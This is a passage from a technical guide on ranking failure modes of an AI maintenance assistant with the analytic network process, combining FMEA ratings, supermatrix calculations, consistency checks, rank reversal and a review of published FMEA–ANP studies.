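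### Drawing the influence map

The team can now draw a map with an arrow wherever one failure mode directly influences another. The analytic network process uses this map to calculate priorities, so an arrow drawn carelessly can change the ranking.

Each arrow needs a mechanism that someone could check. For example, "Old text leaves gaps, and the model fills them" is specific enough to test, while "Old procedures affect answer quality" is too vague. If nobody can state such a mechanism, the team should leave the arrow out.

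The team should also record the evidence for each arrow, ranking experiments above past incidents and past incidents above opinion. An arrow supported only by opinion can stay if the mechanism is convincing, but the team should label it so that they know what to test first.

| Arrow | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F1 → F2 | Old text leaves gaps, and the model fills them | Test with 200 questions |
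| F1 → F4 | The order copies part numbers from the retrieved procedure | Two past orders named a discontinued seal |
| F2 → F3 | The checker can pass an unsupported instruction only if the model writes one | Follows from the definition of F3 |
| F2 → F4 | The order copies values from the model's answer | One past order contained an invented value |
| F3 → F2 | Once the checker approves an answer, only the technician can catch the error | Technicians missed 55 of 70 planted errors |
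| F3 → F4 | The supervisor looks less closely at orders marked as checked | Opinion: the supervisor's own account |
| F4 → F1 | Finished orders enter the store and bring up the revision they cite | Search logs |

Weak arrows should be removed from the map. If everything influences everything, as in Jonnala and colleagues' tables, the map doesn't show where to act, and every extra arrow adds comparisons later. One engineer suggests an arrow from F1 to F3, because the checker might miss more errors when it compares an answer with outdated text. The team plants errors in answers checked against outdated text and in answers checked against current text. The checker stops about three in ten errors either way, so the team leaves the arrow out. For a borderline arrow, the team can calculate the ranking with and without it, and drop the arrow if the first few places stay the same.

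The map should show only direct influence. F1 influences F3 through F2, but the arrows from F1 to F2 and from F2 to F3 already represent that. If the team drew its arrows from the DEMATEL totals, the analytic network process would count the same chain twice.

A shared cause should be a separate item on the map, with an arrow to each failure it produces. An arrow between the two failures would wrongly suggest that fixing one prevents the other. Here the shared cause is the outdated equipment list. The team corrects it in an afternoon, arranges for someone to update it whenever a machine changes, and keeps the map to four items.

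Even a careful map can leave out how failures combine. An invented value gets into a work order only if the model writes it and the checker passes it. The map has one arrow from F2 to F4 and another from F3 to F4, but they don't show that this route needs both failures at once.

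## Calculating a ranking with the analytic network process

The analytic network process (ANP) turns the influence map into a ranking. The team compares causes in pairs, and ANP converts the comparisons into each cause's share of the influence on a failure mode. It puts the shares into a table that Saaty calls the supermatrix, then multiplies the table by itself many times to get the priorities. ANP takes the pairwise comparisons and the way of converting them into shares from Saaty's earlier method, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP).

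### Turning comparisons into weights

AHP arranges a decision in levels, with a goal at the top, criteria below it and the options at the bottom. Saaty (2004), in *Decision Making*, uses the example of someone choosing which of four American cities to live in. The person compares five criteria in pairs, then compares the cities in pairs on each criterion. Family has a weight of 0.433, and Pittsburgh's share on that criterion is 0.635, so family adds 0.433 × 0.635 = 0.275 to Pittsburgh's score. The other four criteria raise Pittsburgh's total to 0.385, ahead of Boston's total of 0.275.

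The answers to these comparisons run from 1 to 9. An answer of 1 means the two items are equally important, 3 means one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. People can also use the numbers in between. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if A compared with B scores 3, B compared with A scores 1/3.

These answers are meant to be ratios, so it makes sense to multiply them, unlike FMEA ratings. The team should ask engineers for a number, such as "three times as much", because an engineer who answers "moderately more" hasn't judged a ratio, and the 3 assigned to that answer comes from Saaty's table.

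Saaty gives some evidence that people can make such judgements. About 30 people compared seven drinks in pairs by how much of each Americans consume. Their judgements gave water a share of 0.327 and coffee 0.177, close to the official figures of 0.330 and 0.180. Their estimate for wine was less accurate, at 0.019 against an actual 0.010. This is encouraging, but engineers may judge failures less accurately, because few of them have seen many wrong work orders, while people see others drinking coffee every day.

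#### The causes of a wrong work order

The maintenance team starts with F4, the wrong work order. It compares three influences on F4: the checker passing a wrong answer (F3), the model giving an unsupported instruction (F2), and F4's own causes. F4's own causes are all those that aren't on the map, such as two pumps having nearly identical names.

The team judges F3 against F2 as 2, F3 against F4's own causes as 3, and F2 against those causes as 2.

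| Influence on F4 | F3 | F2 | Own causes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.54 |
| F2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Own causes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.16 |

The judgements are slightly inconsistent. The two judgements of 2 together imply that F3 matters four times as much as the own causes, but the team said three times. The weights therefore have to be a compromise.

Saaty's compromise is the principal eigenvector, a set of weights that reproduces itself. To test a set of weights, multiply each judgement in a row by the weight of the item at the top of its column, and add up the row. If the row totals are in the same proportions as the weights, the weights are right. In symbols,

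A × w = λ × w,

where A is the table of judgements, w is the list of weights and λ is a single number, the principal eigenvalue.

Repeating the test finds the weights from any starting point. With equal weights, the row totals are 6, 3.5 and 1.83, or 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16 after dividing by their sum. Using these as the new weights gives 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and further rounds leave these values the same to two decimal places. The final weights make F3 about 1.8 times as important as F2 and 3.3 times as important as the own causes, close to the team's answers of 2 and 3.

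#### Checking consistency

When all the judgements agree, λ equals n, the number of items. Any disagreement makes it larger. Saaty measures the disagreement with a consistency index,

consistency index = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1),

and divides that by the average index for tables filled with random judgements, which gives the consistency ratio.

For F4, λ is 3.009, so the index is 0.0046. Saaty simulated 50,000 random tables of each size and found an average index of 0.52 for three items. Wang and Rangaiah's (2025) chapter in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* uses 0.58, from an older set of Saaty's simulations. Dividing F4's index by either average gives a ratio of about 0.01.

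The usual limit for the consistency ratio is 0.10. If the team had judged F4's own causes to be twice as important as F2, instead of the other way round, the ratio would be about 0.13 and the team would look again at its answers. Saaty advises starting with the most inconsistent judgement and asking whether the person would accept a value that fits better. He defends the limit by arguing that people need some inconsistency to change their minds, but not enough to upset their thinking. The limit is a reasonable convention, though the value 0.10 does not follow from the mathematics.

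With more than about seven items, as in a long worksheet, it becomes hard to tell which AHP judgement is causing the inconsistency. The AHP scale also stops at 9, so items that differ by more than a factor of 9 have to go into separate groups linked by a shared member. Saaty uses three such groups to compare a cherry tomato with a large watermelon, and concludes that the watermelon is about 488 times as big. Failure rates on the radiotherapy scale differ by a factor of at least 500, so a team comparing them in pairs would also need linked groups. The team could more easily enter measured rates directly, which Saaty allows.

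### From a hierarchy to a network

In a hierarchy, items influence only items on other levels. The assistant's failure modes have no top or bottom level, because F4 influences F1, which influences F4 in turn through F2 and F3. *Fundamentals of the Analytic Network Process* (Saaty, 1999) allows for such loops by replacing levels with groups called clusters. Any item can influence any other, in the same cluster or a different one.

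The team has to decide what kind of influence to compare. Saaty calls this the control criterion, and each control criterion gets its own network. For a large decision, he uses separate networks for benefits, opportunities, costs and risks. The maintenance team needs only one network, whose control criterion is how much each failure mode contributes to the occurrence of another.

That choice removes the arrow from F3 to F2, because that arrow is about detection, not occurrence. The team has also removed the arrow from F1 to F4, because the assistant now takes part numbers from the current parts list instead of the retrieved procedure. Five arrows are left.

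The comparison question can be asked in either direction. Saaty asks which of two items influences a given item more, whereas Wang and Rangaiah describe the column as showing what the given item influences. A team that mixed the two readings would rank some failure modes by how much they influence others and some by how much others influence them. Saaty lets the analyst choose a direction but insists on keeping to it throughout. The maintenance team wants to find what to fix, so it looks for causes.

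#### Filling in the supermatrix

Each column of the supermatrix shows how the influence on one failure mode is divided among its sources. The team rounds the weights in F4's column to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each of the other columns has only two entries, so it needs only one comparison, which can't be inconsistent.

| Share of ↓ in the influence on → | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: superseded procedure | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
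| F2: unsupported instruction | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| F3: checker passes a wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| F4: wrong work order | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the F1 column, 0.7 of the influence on superseded retrievals comes from F1's own causes, mainly old revisions that nobody has removed. The other 0.3 comes from wrong work orders in the store.

Some of these numbers are doubtful. The engineers settled on 0.4 for F1's share of F2 in discussion, but they measured about 0.2 in their test with 200 questions. The 2 to 1 judgement between F3 and F2 doesn't correspond to anything they could count. An invented value gets into an order only if both failures occur, so preventing either would stop it, and how to divide the blame between them is a matter of opinion.

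Teams that have already rated direct influence for DEMATEL can save time on the comparisons. Kadoić, Begičević Ređep and Divjak, in *Decision Making with the Analytic Network Process*, suggest dividing each rating by the total for its column, so that a column with ratings of 2 and 3 gives shares of 0.4 and 0.6. In its grid, the maintenance team rated F3's influence on F4 as 2 and F2's as 1, which is the same 2 to 1 ratio as in the comparison. The shares still depend on how the DEMATEL levels are numbered.

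### Passing the RPNs back to the causes

Multiplying the team's RPNs by the supermatrix moves points from each failure mode to the failure modes that contribute to it. F4 starts with 135 points. Half of them (67.5) go to F3, three tenths (40.5) go to F2, and the remaining 27 stay with F4. F4 also receives 36 from F1, so it has 63 after the multiplication.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
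| RPN | 120 | 210 | 180 | 135 |
| After 1 round | 168 | 220.5 | 193.5 | 63 |
| After 2 rounds | 206 | 209 | 167 | 63 |
| After 4 rounds | 237 | 184 | 141 | 83 |
| Limit | 235 | 176 | 147 | 88 |

The total stays at 645 because every column of the supermatrix adds up to 1. In one round, F1 gains 48 points because old procedures contribute to unsupported instructions, while F4 loses more than half of its points because it mostly results from other failures.

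But one round counts only direct causes. None of F4's points have reached F1, although a superseded procedure can start the sequence that ends in a wrong order. Further rounds carry the points along longer chains, and ANP continues until each failure mode's points stop changing.

The settled values are the limit priorities. The team can find them without repeated multiplication, because in the limit each failure mode gives away as many points as it receives:

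- F1 gives away 0.3 of its points and receives 0.4 of F2's, so 0.3 × F1 = 0.4 × F2.
- F4 gives away 0.8 of its points and receives 0.3 of F1's, so 0.8 × F4 = 0.3 × F1.
- F3 gives away 0.3 of its points and receives 0.5 of F4's, so 0.3 × F3 = 0.5 × F4.

If F2 is 3, then F1 is 4, F4 is 1.5 and F3 is 2.5. These add up to 11, so the limit priorities are 4/11 for F1, 3/11 for F2, 2.5/11 for F3 and 1.5/11 for F4. Using the unrounded weights for F4's causes would change each priority by less than 0.01.

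### Why the limit ignores the ratings

The RPNs don't appear in those three equations. The team ends with the same shares whatever points it starts with. If all 645 points begin on F4, for example, every failure mode is within two points of its limit in the table after ten rounds.

To see why, take two different sets of starting points with the same total. The first set has more points than the second on some failure modes and fewer on others, and the surpluses and shortfalls are equal in total. Each round spreads them over the failure modes, and they cancel when they land on the same one. After enough rounds, the two sets become indistinguishable. This works as long as points can get from any failure mode to any other and don't just circulate in step, as they would if each failure mode passed all its points to the next in a ring.

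If the factory learned that wrong work orders were killing people and F4's RPN doubled to 270, the total would rise to 780, but F4's share would still be 1.5/11. ANP on its own measures where influence comes from and does not use the ratings.

Kadoić (2018), in *Characteristics of the Analytic Network Process, a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Method*, found the same thing in an ordinary decision problem. He took a network of seven criteria and three options and changed how much each criterion mattered to the overall goal, almost doubling the weight of one, but the final priorities stayed the same. The goal influences the network but receives no influence back, so its effect disappears as the rounds go on. He concluded that analysts could leave out the goal and its comparisons. That would be the wrong lesson for a team ranking failures, because severity is one of the main reasons to rank a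 failure highly.

#### Why the most severe failure comes last

F4 gets the lowest priority despite its severity of 9. It is near the end of most chains, so it receives points only from F1 and quickly passes most of them on.

Each failure mode's own causes also have a large effect on the ranking. F1 keeps 0.7 of its points in each round and F4 keeps only 0.2, so points stay on F1 for much longer. If the team left out own causes and rescaled each column to add up to 1, F1, F2 and F4 would tie for first place with 8/29 each, and F3 would come last with 5/29. F4 would move from last to joint first even though the relative influence of the other failure modes in each column would stay the same.

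Kadoić notes that ANP theory doesn't settle whether an item should depend on itself. Saaty's example of self-influence is the electricity industry, which uses some of its own electricity. The failures' own causes in the maintenance team's network are different, because a wrong pump name doesn't come from earlier wrong orders. Including them still makes sense, since otherwise the team would be claiming that F1 comes entirely from F4. But the team should estimate them as carefully as the arrows.

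An error in an arrow's weight can also change the order. If the measured 0.2 replaces the engineers' 0.4 for F1's share of F2, F2 has a priority of 3/7 and F1 has 2/7, so F2 ranks first. When a team has a measurement, it should use that instead of the comparison.

### Giving the ratings a place in the network

Kadoić's goal had no effect because no points flowed back to it. Adding a node for the RPNs that receives part of every column solves this. In each round, some of the points then return to this node, which redistributes them in proportion to the RPNs.

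The node's column contains each RPN divided by 645. The team gives the node half of every other column, which halves the existing entries.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Ratings node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.186 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.326 |
| F3 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.279 |
| F4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.209 |
| Ratings node | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

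In the limit, the node has a third of the total. Leaving it out and rescaling the other values to sum to 645 gives F2 about 210, F3 177, F1 157 and F4 101. This is the RPN order with F1 and F4 swapped.

The result is a weighted average of the rounds in the previous calculation. Half of the weight goes to the original RPNs, a quarter to the points after one round, an eighth to the points after two rounds, and so on. Long chains still count, but less, which seems right given how uncertain each link is. The order also stays the same when F1's influence is corrected from 0.4 to 0.2, with scores of 243 for F2, 176 for F3, 130 for F1 and 97 for F4.

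The extra node has a precedent in Kadoić's "fictive alternative", which takes half of most columns and returns equal shares to all the criteria so that a criterion doesn't fall to zero because nothing depends on it. The maintenance team's node serves the same purpose but returns the RPNs instead of equal shares. The calculation also resembles PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which repeatedly sends part of each page's score back to a fixed starting distribution. *PageRank vs. ANP* (Marcon, Carpitella and Certa, 2023) proposes PageRank as an alternative to ANP for ranking maintenance work on water systems and reports comparable performance.

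#### How large a share to give it

In Saaty's terms, the failure modes form one cluster and the ratings node forms another. Each cluster's entries in a column add up to 1, so the whole column adds up to 2. To make the column add up to 1, the team weights the clusters by comparing their importance, then multiplies each cluster's entries by its weight. Two equally important clusters each get a weight of 0.5.

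Saaty insists that this step does more than make the columns add up, because how much an item matters depends on the group it belongs to. He gives the example of people who are impressed when someone announces "the president", until they hear that it is the president of the garbage collection association.

For a ratings node, though, the comparison is hard to interpret, because someone has to judge how many times more the RPNs matter than the links between failures. Wang and Rangaiah assume a comparable number in their example, giving the options three times the weight of the criteria. The maintenance team can at least see how each answer would affect the ranking.

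| Ratings against links | Node's share | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 100% | 120 | 210 | 180 | 135 | F2, F3, F4, F1 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 125 | 211 | 181 | 128 | F2, F3, F4, F1 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 135 | 212 | 181 | 117 | F2, F3, F1, F4 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 157 | 210 | 177 | 101 | F2, F3, F1, F4 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 189 | 200 | 166 | 90 | F2, F1, F3, F4 |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 215 | 188 | 155 | 87 | F1, F2, F3, F4 |
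| Links only | 0% | 235 | 176 | 147 | 88 | F1, F2, F3, F4 |

F1 climbs from last place to first as the node's share falls. It passes F4 at about 88%, F3 at about 37%, and F2 at about 20%. A team that tried several shares could choose the ranking it preferred, so it should fix the share before calculating anything.

One way to choose is to decide how far back along the chain the ranking should go. The average number of rounds the points go through is the weight on links divided by the weight on ratings, so a ratings-to-links ratio of 1 to 1 gives one round, 1 to 3 gives three, and 1 to 9 gives nine. The maintenance team trusts its individual arrows more than its longer chains, so an average of one round is a sensible choice. F2 and F3 lead at that setting, and they would still lead at any share from 40% to 100%.

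#### What happens when the team breaks the loop

If the team stops wrong work orders from entering the store, F4 no longer contributes to F1, so F1's own causes have the full weight of 1.0 in its column. Without the ratings node, F1 receives points but never passes any on. In the limit, it holds all 645 points and the other three failure modes have none.

The node prevents that collapse, and the scores are now 202 for F2, 201 for F1, 167 for F3 and 75 for F4. Oddly, F1 has risen from 157 because of a repair that made it less common. If the team lowers F1's occurrence rating from 6 to 5 to reflect the repair, F1 scores 181, which is still above 157.

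This happens because every column has to add up to 1. When one source of influence disappears, the shares of the others rise even if they have not become any stronger. Kadoić similarly complains that two equal influences get 0.5 each, so the supermatrix does not show whether both are strong or both are negligible. To measure whether a repair worked, the team therefore needs to count failures before and after it rather than rely on the change in the failure mode's score.

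### Entering severity, occurrence and detection separately

The ratings node passes on any defect in the RPNs, including their dependence on how the rating levels are numbered.

The alternative is to replace the single node with three, one for each rating. Studies that combine FMEA with ANP often do something similar. For example, *ANP/RPN* (Zammori and Gabbrielli, 2012) splits severity, occurrence and detectability into sub-criteria and places the interacting causes of failure beneath them. A simpler version is enough for the maintenance assistant.

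The team first compares the three criteria in pairs, rating severity over occurrence as 2, severity over detection as 3, and occurrence over detection as 2. These are the same ratings as for F4's causes, so the weights are again 0.54 for severity, 0.30 for occurrence and 0.16 for detection. Unlike the RPN, this method lets the team give severity more weight than detection.

It then finds each failure mode's share of each criterion:

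- For severity, it judges F4 to be twice as harmful as F2, F2 twice as harmful as F1, and F1 twice as harmful as F3, which gives proportions of 8, 4, 2 and 1.
- For occurrence, it uses rates instead of comparisons. The sample of 500 answers gave 2.8% for F1, 1.2% for F2 and 1.0% for F3. F4 has no measured rate, so the team uses 0.3%, the middle of the range for its level.
- For detection, it uses the chance of missing the failure. That is 55% for F2 and about 88% for F3. For F1 and F4 it takes the middle of the range for their levels, 35% and 45%.

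| | Severity (0.54) | Occurrence (0.30) | Detection (0.16) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.133 | 0.528 | 0.157 | 0.254 |
| F2 | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| F3 | 0.067 | 0.189 | 0.395 | 0.156 |
| F4 | 0.533 | 0.057 | 0.202 | 0.338 |

Half of each failure mode's column in the supermatrix goes to the three nodes in proportion to their weights: 0.27 to severity, 0.15 to occurrence and 0.08 to detection. The failure modes' limit values, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.280 for F1, 0.275 for F2, 0.234 for F4 and 0.210 for F3. F4 is no longer last, and F1 and F2 are too close to separate.

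These numbers don't depend on how anyone labelled the levels from 1 to 10, except where the team used a level to fill in a missing measurement. But AHP adds the scores for the criteria, which is questionable for risks because expected harm is the severity of a failure multiplied by how often it occurs and by the chance that nobody catches it. When the scores are added, a failure that never happened still gets its full points for severity.

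The team can now multiply the columns, because all three contain ratios. The products give F2 a share of 0.40, F1 0.30, F4 0.16 and F3 0.13. If a single node has these shares and takes half of each column, the limit is 0.353 for F2, 0.339 for F1, 0.160 for F4 and 0.148 for F3, which puts the wrong work order last again. The product is the better choice here if the team believes its claim that a wrong work order is eight times as harmful as a checker failure.

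Comparing every pair of failure modes on every criterion would take too many judgements for a long worksheet. Saaty offers a ratings version of AHP in which people compare the levels of each scale instead of the items. In his city example, five levels of cultural life, from "extreme" down to "tad", have values of 1.000, 0.411, 0.188, 0.106 and 0.052, so the steps are far from equal. Each city then gets the value of its level. A severity scale with five levels would need ten comparisons, whether the worksheet had four rows or 300.

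The two versions can give different rankings. In Saaty's example, comparing the cities directly puts Pittsburgh first and Bethesda third, while rating them by level puts Bethesda first and Pittsburgh second. The criteria weights also differ slightly between the two calculations, so the method isn't the only possible reason for the change. As a check, a team using levels for a long list could compare its top ten failure modes directly.

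## Checking an ANP ranking: published cases and known weaknesses

The maintenance team's ANP rankings put F2 first or almost first in every version that includes the ratings, but F3 comes second when the team enters RPNs and last when it enters measured rates. The calculation can't show which order is better. Published studies could help if any had checked an ANP ranking against the failures that followed.

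### What the published networks connect

Studies that combine FMEA with ANP differ mainly in what the network connects. Zammori and Gabbrielli connect the causes of failure. They compare causes in pairs instead of rating them from tables of descriptions, because they consider such tables vague and unreliable. A team can also enter measurements where it has them.

Karamoozian and Wu (2020), in *A hybrid risk prioritization approach in construction projects*, connect the failure modes themselves, as the maintenance team does. In their example, a commercial building project, they score each failure mode with a fuzzy RPN, use fuzzy DEMATEL to estimate how the failure modes influence one another, and calculate ANP weights from those estimates. Then they multiply each failure mode's score by its ANP weight.

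This multiplication keeps the ratings from disappearing in the limit. For the maintenance assistant, the limit priorities of F1 to F4 are in the proportions 4, 3, 2.5 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the RPNs gives 630 for F2, 480 for F1, 450 for F3 and about 203 for F4. But the method fails if the team stops wrong work orders from entering the store, because F1 then holds all the points in the limit and the other three failure modes score zero, including the one with a severity of 9.

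A version from 2022 connects the criteria instead of the failures. Five experts used it to rank 14 ways a hospital's information system could fail. They split severity, occurrence and detection into 11 narrower criteria, such as financial loss, repeatability and false alarms, and drew arrows between criteria that affect each other. For example, faster detection can limit the damage. This network changes how much each criterion counts, but it can't show that one failure mode causes another.

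The hospital's experts could also express doubt. One was 30% sure that occurrence was slightly less important than severity and 60% sure that the two were equally important. The method averages such an answer into a single number, so the final ranking doesn't show how unsure the expert was.

In *A Decision Support Tool Based on ANP and FMEA*, De Felice and Petrillo studied the European Train Control System, which is meant to replace Europe's incompatible railway signalling systems. They ranked 15 components for maintenance using a network that links components, failure causes, failure modes and effects. Their FMEA step assumes that no two failures happen at once, but they observe that a system rarely fails from a single cause, so they use fault trees to capture combinations of failures.

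De Felice and Petrillo's results are hard to check. Two splitter modules have the same failure rate, but one has the fifth-highest priority for preventive maintenance (0.26) and the other has the lowest (0.13). There may be a good reason for this, such as a difference in what the modules do, but De Felice and Petrillo don't give the comparisons that produced these priorities. They also don't explain why the 15 priorities add up to 3.44 instead of 1.

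### No test against later failures

Nobody seems to have tested any of these rankings against later failures. Zammori and Gabbrielli say that a case study confirms the quality of their approach, and Karamoozian and Wu say that theirs revealed the important failure modes, but neither summary mentions which failures occurred afterwards. De Felice and Petrillo don't compare their ranking with later failures or with an RPN ranking. Silvestri, De Felice and colleagues, in *Proposal of a New Methodology for the Improvement of Risk Analysis*, leave validation and a comparison with ordinary FMEA to later work.

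The researchers did compare the hospital ranking with those from ordinary FMEA and three methods based on AHP. The orders were similar, which they took as support for their method. But they converted one expert's pairwise judgements into ordinary ratings for the comparison, so the rankings came from the same opinions. If that expert was wrong about how often the server fails, the rankings share the mistake. Close agreement with the RPN ranking also weakens the case for the extra work of using ANP.

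Other studies rely on the same kind of check. For instance, *Improved decision model for evaluating risks* uses fuzzy ANP and FMEA to choose between construction projects, and compares its method with other popular ones. Such a comparison can show that the methods disagree, but not which one is right.

Testing a ranking against real failures would be difficult. If a team fixes the failure modes at the top of its list, they should become rarer, which would make a good ranking look like a bad prediction. It makes more sense to test the causal relationships in the ANP model. Superseded procedures are involved in about a fifth of the assistant's unsupported instructions, so removing them all should reduce F2 from 1.2% of answers to about 0.96%. The team would have to read about 29,000 answers before the repair and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small. A controlled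 test, like the one with 200 questions, would take much less work.

### The nearest study of AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls for ways to model correlated failures across AI systems and suggests network models. But nobody seems to have published an ANP ranking of AI failure modes. Aksoy uses a fuzzy version of AHP to rank language models on five aspects of trust, including robustness and safety, but this helps people choose a model rather than decide which failure to fix.

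The nearest study, *A Multi-Criteria and Empirical Study for Determining the Influencing Factors* (Alcalá, de Nicolas and colleagues, 2026), used ANP to rank 13 factors that affect whether companies adopt generative AI successfully. Three specialists mapped which factors influence which, keeping an arrow if at least two of them agreed on it. They kept 74 of the 156 possible arrows. Twelve senior technology managers at Spanish companies then each made 71 comparisons.

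Culture had the highest priority, 0.18, followed by governance at 0.15. Data and IT infrastructure got only 0.02. Alcalá and colleagues concede that this might seem counterintuitive. They suggest that some companies already have good data systems, while others think of generative AI as a cloud service that doesn't depend on their own systems.

A simpler explanation is that infrastructure has just one outgoing arrow on the map, to business processes, and a factor's limit priority comes entirely from the factors it influences. Infrastructure has a 0.136 share of the influence on business processes, which have a priority of 0.12, so its priority is 0.136 × 0.12, or about 0.02. Even if the managers had given infrastructure all of the organisational influence on business processes, its priority would have been only about 0.05, so the three specialists had largely determined its low rank before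 the managers made any comparisons.

The study also reports a strong influence of company size on public policies, with a share of 0.667. This number comes from how the factors were grouped. Company size was the only organisational factor with an arrow to public policies, so it received the whole weight of the organisational group without any manager comparing it with another factor.

Readers can find these things because Alcalá and colleagues published their matrices. A team that uses ANP for AI failures should also publish its matrices and check for items that have only one outgoing arrow or are alone in their group.

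### Adding a failure mode can reverse the order of others

Suppose the maintenance team discovers a fifth failure mode, F5, in which the assistant cuts off the end of a long answer. This happens in 5% of answers, and technicians miss it 5% of the time. It does half as much harm as a checker failure. It neither causes nor results from the other four failure modes. The team adds it to the version of ANP that has separate nodes for severity, occurrence and detection.

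| | Priority before adding F5 | Priority after adding F5 |
|---|---|---|
| F1: superseded procedure | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| F2: unsupported instruction | 0.275 | 0.236 |
| F3: checker passes a wrong answer | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| F4: wrong work order | 0.234 | 0.212 |
| F5: answer cut off | – | 0.167 |

F1 falls from first place to third, although nothing about superseded procedures has changed. It ranked first before because it had 53% of the total occurrence. F5 is so common that F1's share drops to 27%, while the severity shares barely change.

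In 1983, Belton and Gear objected to AHP by showing that adding a copy of one option could reverse the order of two others, a problem called rank reversal. Dyer argued in 1990 that it made the method's rankings arbitrary. ANP has the same problem because it uses the same kind of shares. Wang and Rangaiah note that many other ranking methods have it too, including simple weighted sums. The RPN does not, because each row's score depends only on its own ratings.

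Saaty replied that a new option can give people a good reason to change their minds about the old ones. This is plausible for purchases, since a buyer may care less about owning a rare model after seeing ten of them. The argument doesn't work for failures, because giving a user a superseded procedure is no less dangerous when the system also cuts off some other answer.

Saaty also offered a version that divides scores by the highest score instead of by their total. This prevents reversals when the new item isn't the highest on any criterion. But F5 is now the most common failure, so adding it would still change the other occurrence scores.

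The maintenance team can avoid the problem by multiplying severity, occurrence and detection before the results enter the network. The ratio between F1's product and F2's then doesn't depend on what else is on the list, and adding an unrelated failure mode reduces all the existing priorities by the same proportion. The single node for RPNs has the same advantage. If a new failure mode does influence the others, the order may rightly change.

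### The number of comparisons

Including each failure mode's own causes, as the maintenance team does, requires more comparisons. The table shows how many one person would make for lists of 10 and 30 failure modes.

| | 10 failure modes | 30 failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FMEA ratings | 30 | 90 |
| Influence, if every failure mode can affect every other | 360 | 12,180 |
| The same, with own causes included | 450 | 13,050 |
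| Influence, if each failure mode has three sources, including its own causes | 30 | 90 |
| Severity, occurrence and detection, comparing every pair | 135 | 1,305 |

At one minute each, 13,050 comparisons would take more than 217 hours. The hospital's experts had fewer to make, but comparing 14 failure modes on 11 criteria still takes 1,001 comparisons per person, not counting questions about the criteria themselves. An ordinary FMEA would have needed 42 ratings.

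Analysts usually reduce the number of questions by drawing fewer arrows. If each failure mode has three sources, there are no more influence questions than FMEA ratings. Alcalá and colleagues would have needed 858 factor comparisons if all 13 factors had influenced each other. They needed only 64 because they drew fewer arrows and compared factors only within the same group. They also left out the even numbers on Saaty's scale to simplify the questionnaire, so a manager who thought one factor mattered twice as much as another had to answer 1 or 3.

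A team can replace most of the remaining comparisons with data. If it has measured occurrence and detection rates, it needs pairwise judgements only for severity. That takes 435 comparisons for 30 failure modes, or 10 if the team compares five severity levels instead.

Language models could make the comparisons with little human effort. *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025) tests whether seven GPT-4 personas can replace a human panel in choosing defences for a corporate data centre. The personas could answer 13,050 questions without fatigue, but because they all run on one model, they are likely to share its mistakes. The maintenance team should also be wary of using the assistant's own model to judge how often that model causes failures.

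### Questions that people can read in different ways

ANP questionnaires often ask which of two things is "more important". In the hospital study, experts judged which of two criteria was more important in determining a failure mode's RPN, and by how much. An expert could reasonably answer by thinking about the worst possible harm, the typical harm, or how much each criterion varies between failure modes.

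The maintenance team's judgement that severity matters twice as much as occurrence has the same problem. Adding F5 reduced the contribution of each percentage point of failure rate to a failure mode's weighted total from 0.057 to 0.029, although nobody had changed their mind about the importance of occurrence. The order reversed because a weight for occurrence has no fixed meaning until someone says how much occurrence it refers to.

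Questions about influence are ambiguous too. The team gave F3 a 0.5 share of the influence on wrong work orders and F2 a 0.3 share. Another team could just as reasonably swap the two shares, because an invented value reaches an order only if both failures occur. In the version that weights RPNs and links equally, the swap reduces F3's score from 177 to 162 and raises F1's from 157 to 160. F2 still ranks first, but F3's lead over F1 shrinks from 20 points to 2.

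Asking for a count removes some of this ambiguity. "Of the next 100 wrong work orders, how many would a working checker have prevented?" is hard to answer, but people can agree on what it means, and the team can later compare the answer with the records. The counts for F2 and F3 may add up to more than 100, because preventing either failure can stop the same wrong order. ANP would convert these counts to shares, so if the overlap is large, the team should keep the counts and treat the shares as approximate.

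### Consistent answers can still be wrong

The team's answers about the causes of wrong work orders easily passed the consistency check. If the team had got all three answers backwards, for example by judging F4's own causes to matter three times as much as F3, the consistency ratio would be exactly the same, because it measures only how well the answers agree with one another, and reversing them all doesn't change that.

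The adoption study shows how much people can disagree even when each person's answers are consistent. Alcalá and colleagues went back to any manager whose answers had an inconsistency above 0.10. They later showed the managers their individual results, and all 12 agreed that these matched what they knew. This is weak evidence that the answers were right, because the results were calculated from those answers. Nine managers had given the most weight to organisational factors, two to environmental ones such as regulation, and one to technology and business. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between industries, though managers in the same industry also disagreed.

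People made fairly accurate comparisons in Saaty's experiment with drinks, but it's less clear how well they would do with AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says the proper use and limits of expert judgement in assessing the most advanced systems are underexplored.

The maintenance team can test its experts by including comparisons it has already measured. For example, it has measured F1 at 2.8% of answers and F2 at 1.2%, so F1 is about 2.3 times as common. If an expert who hasn't seen these figures says that F2 is three times as common as F1, that expert's judgments should probably get little weight in the comparisons that nobody has measured.

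### Counting the same failure twice

The 5 checker failures (F3) in the team's sample are among its 6 unsupported instructions (F2), so the two failure modes account for 6 faulty answers, not 11. But the team gives each mode a full RPN, so it enters 390 points into the network for mostly the same harm.

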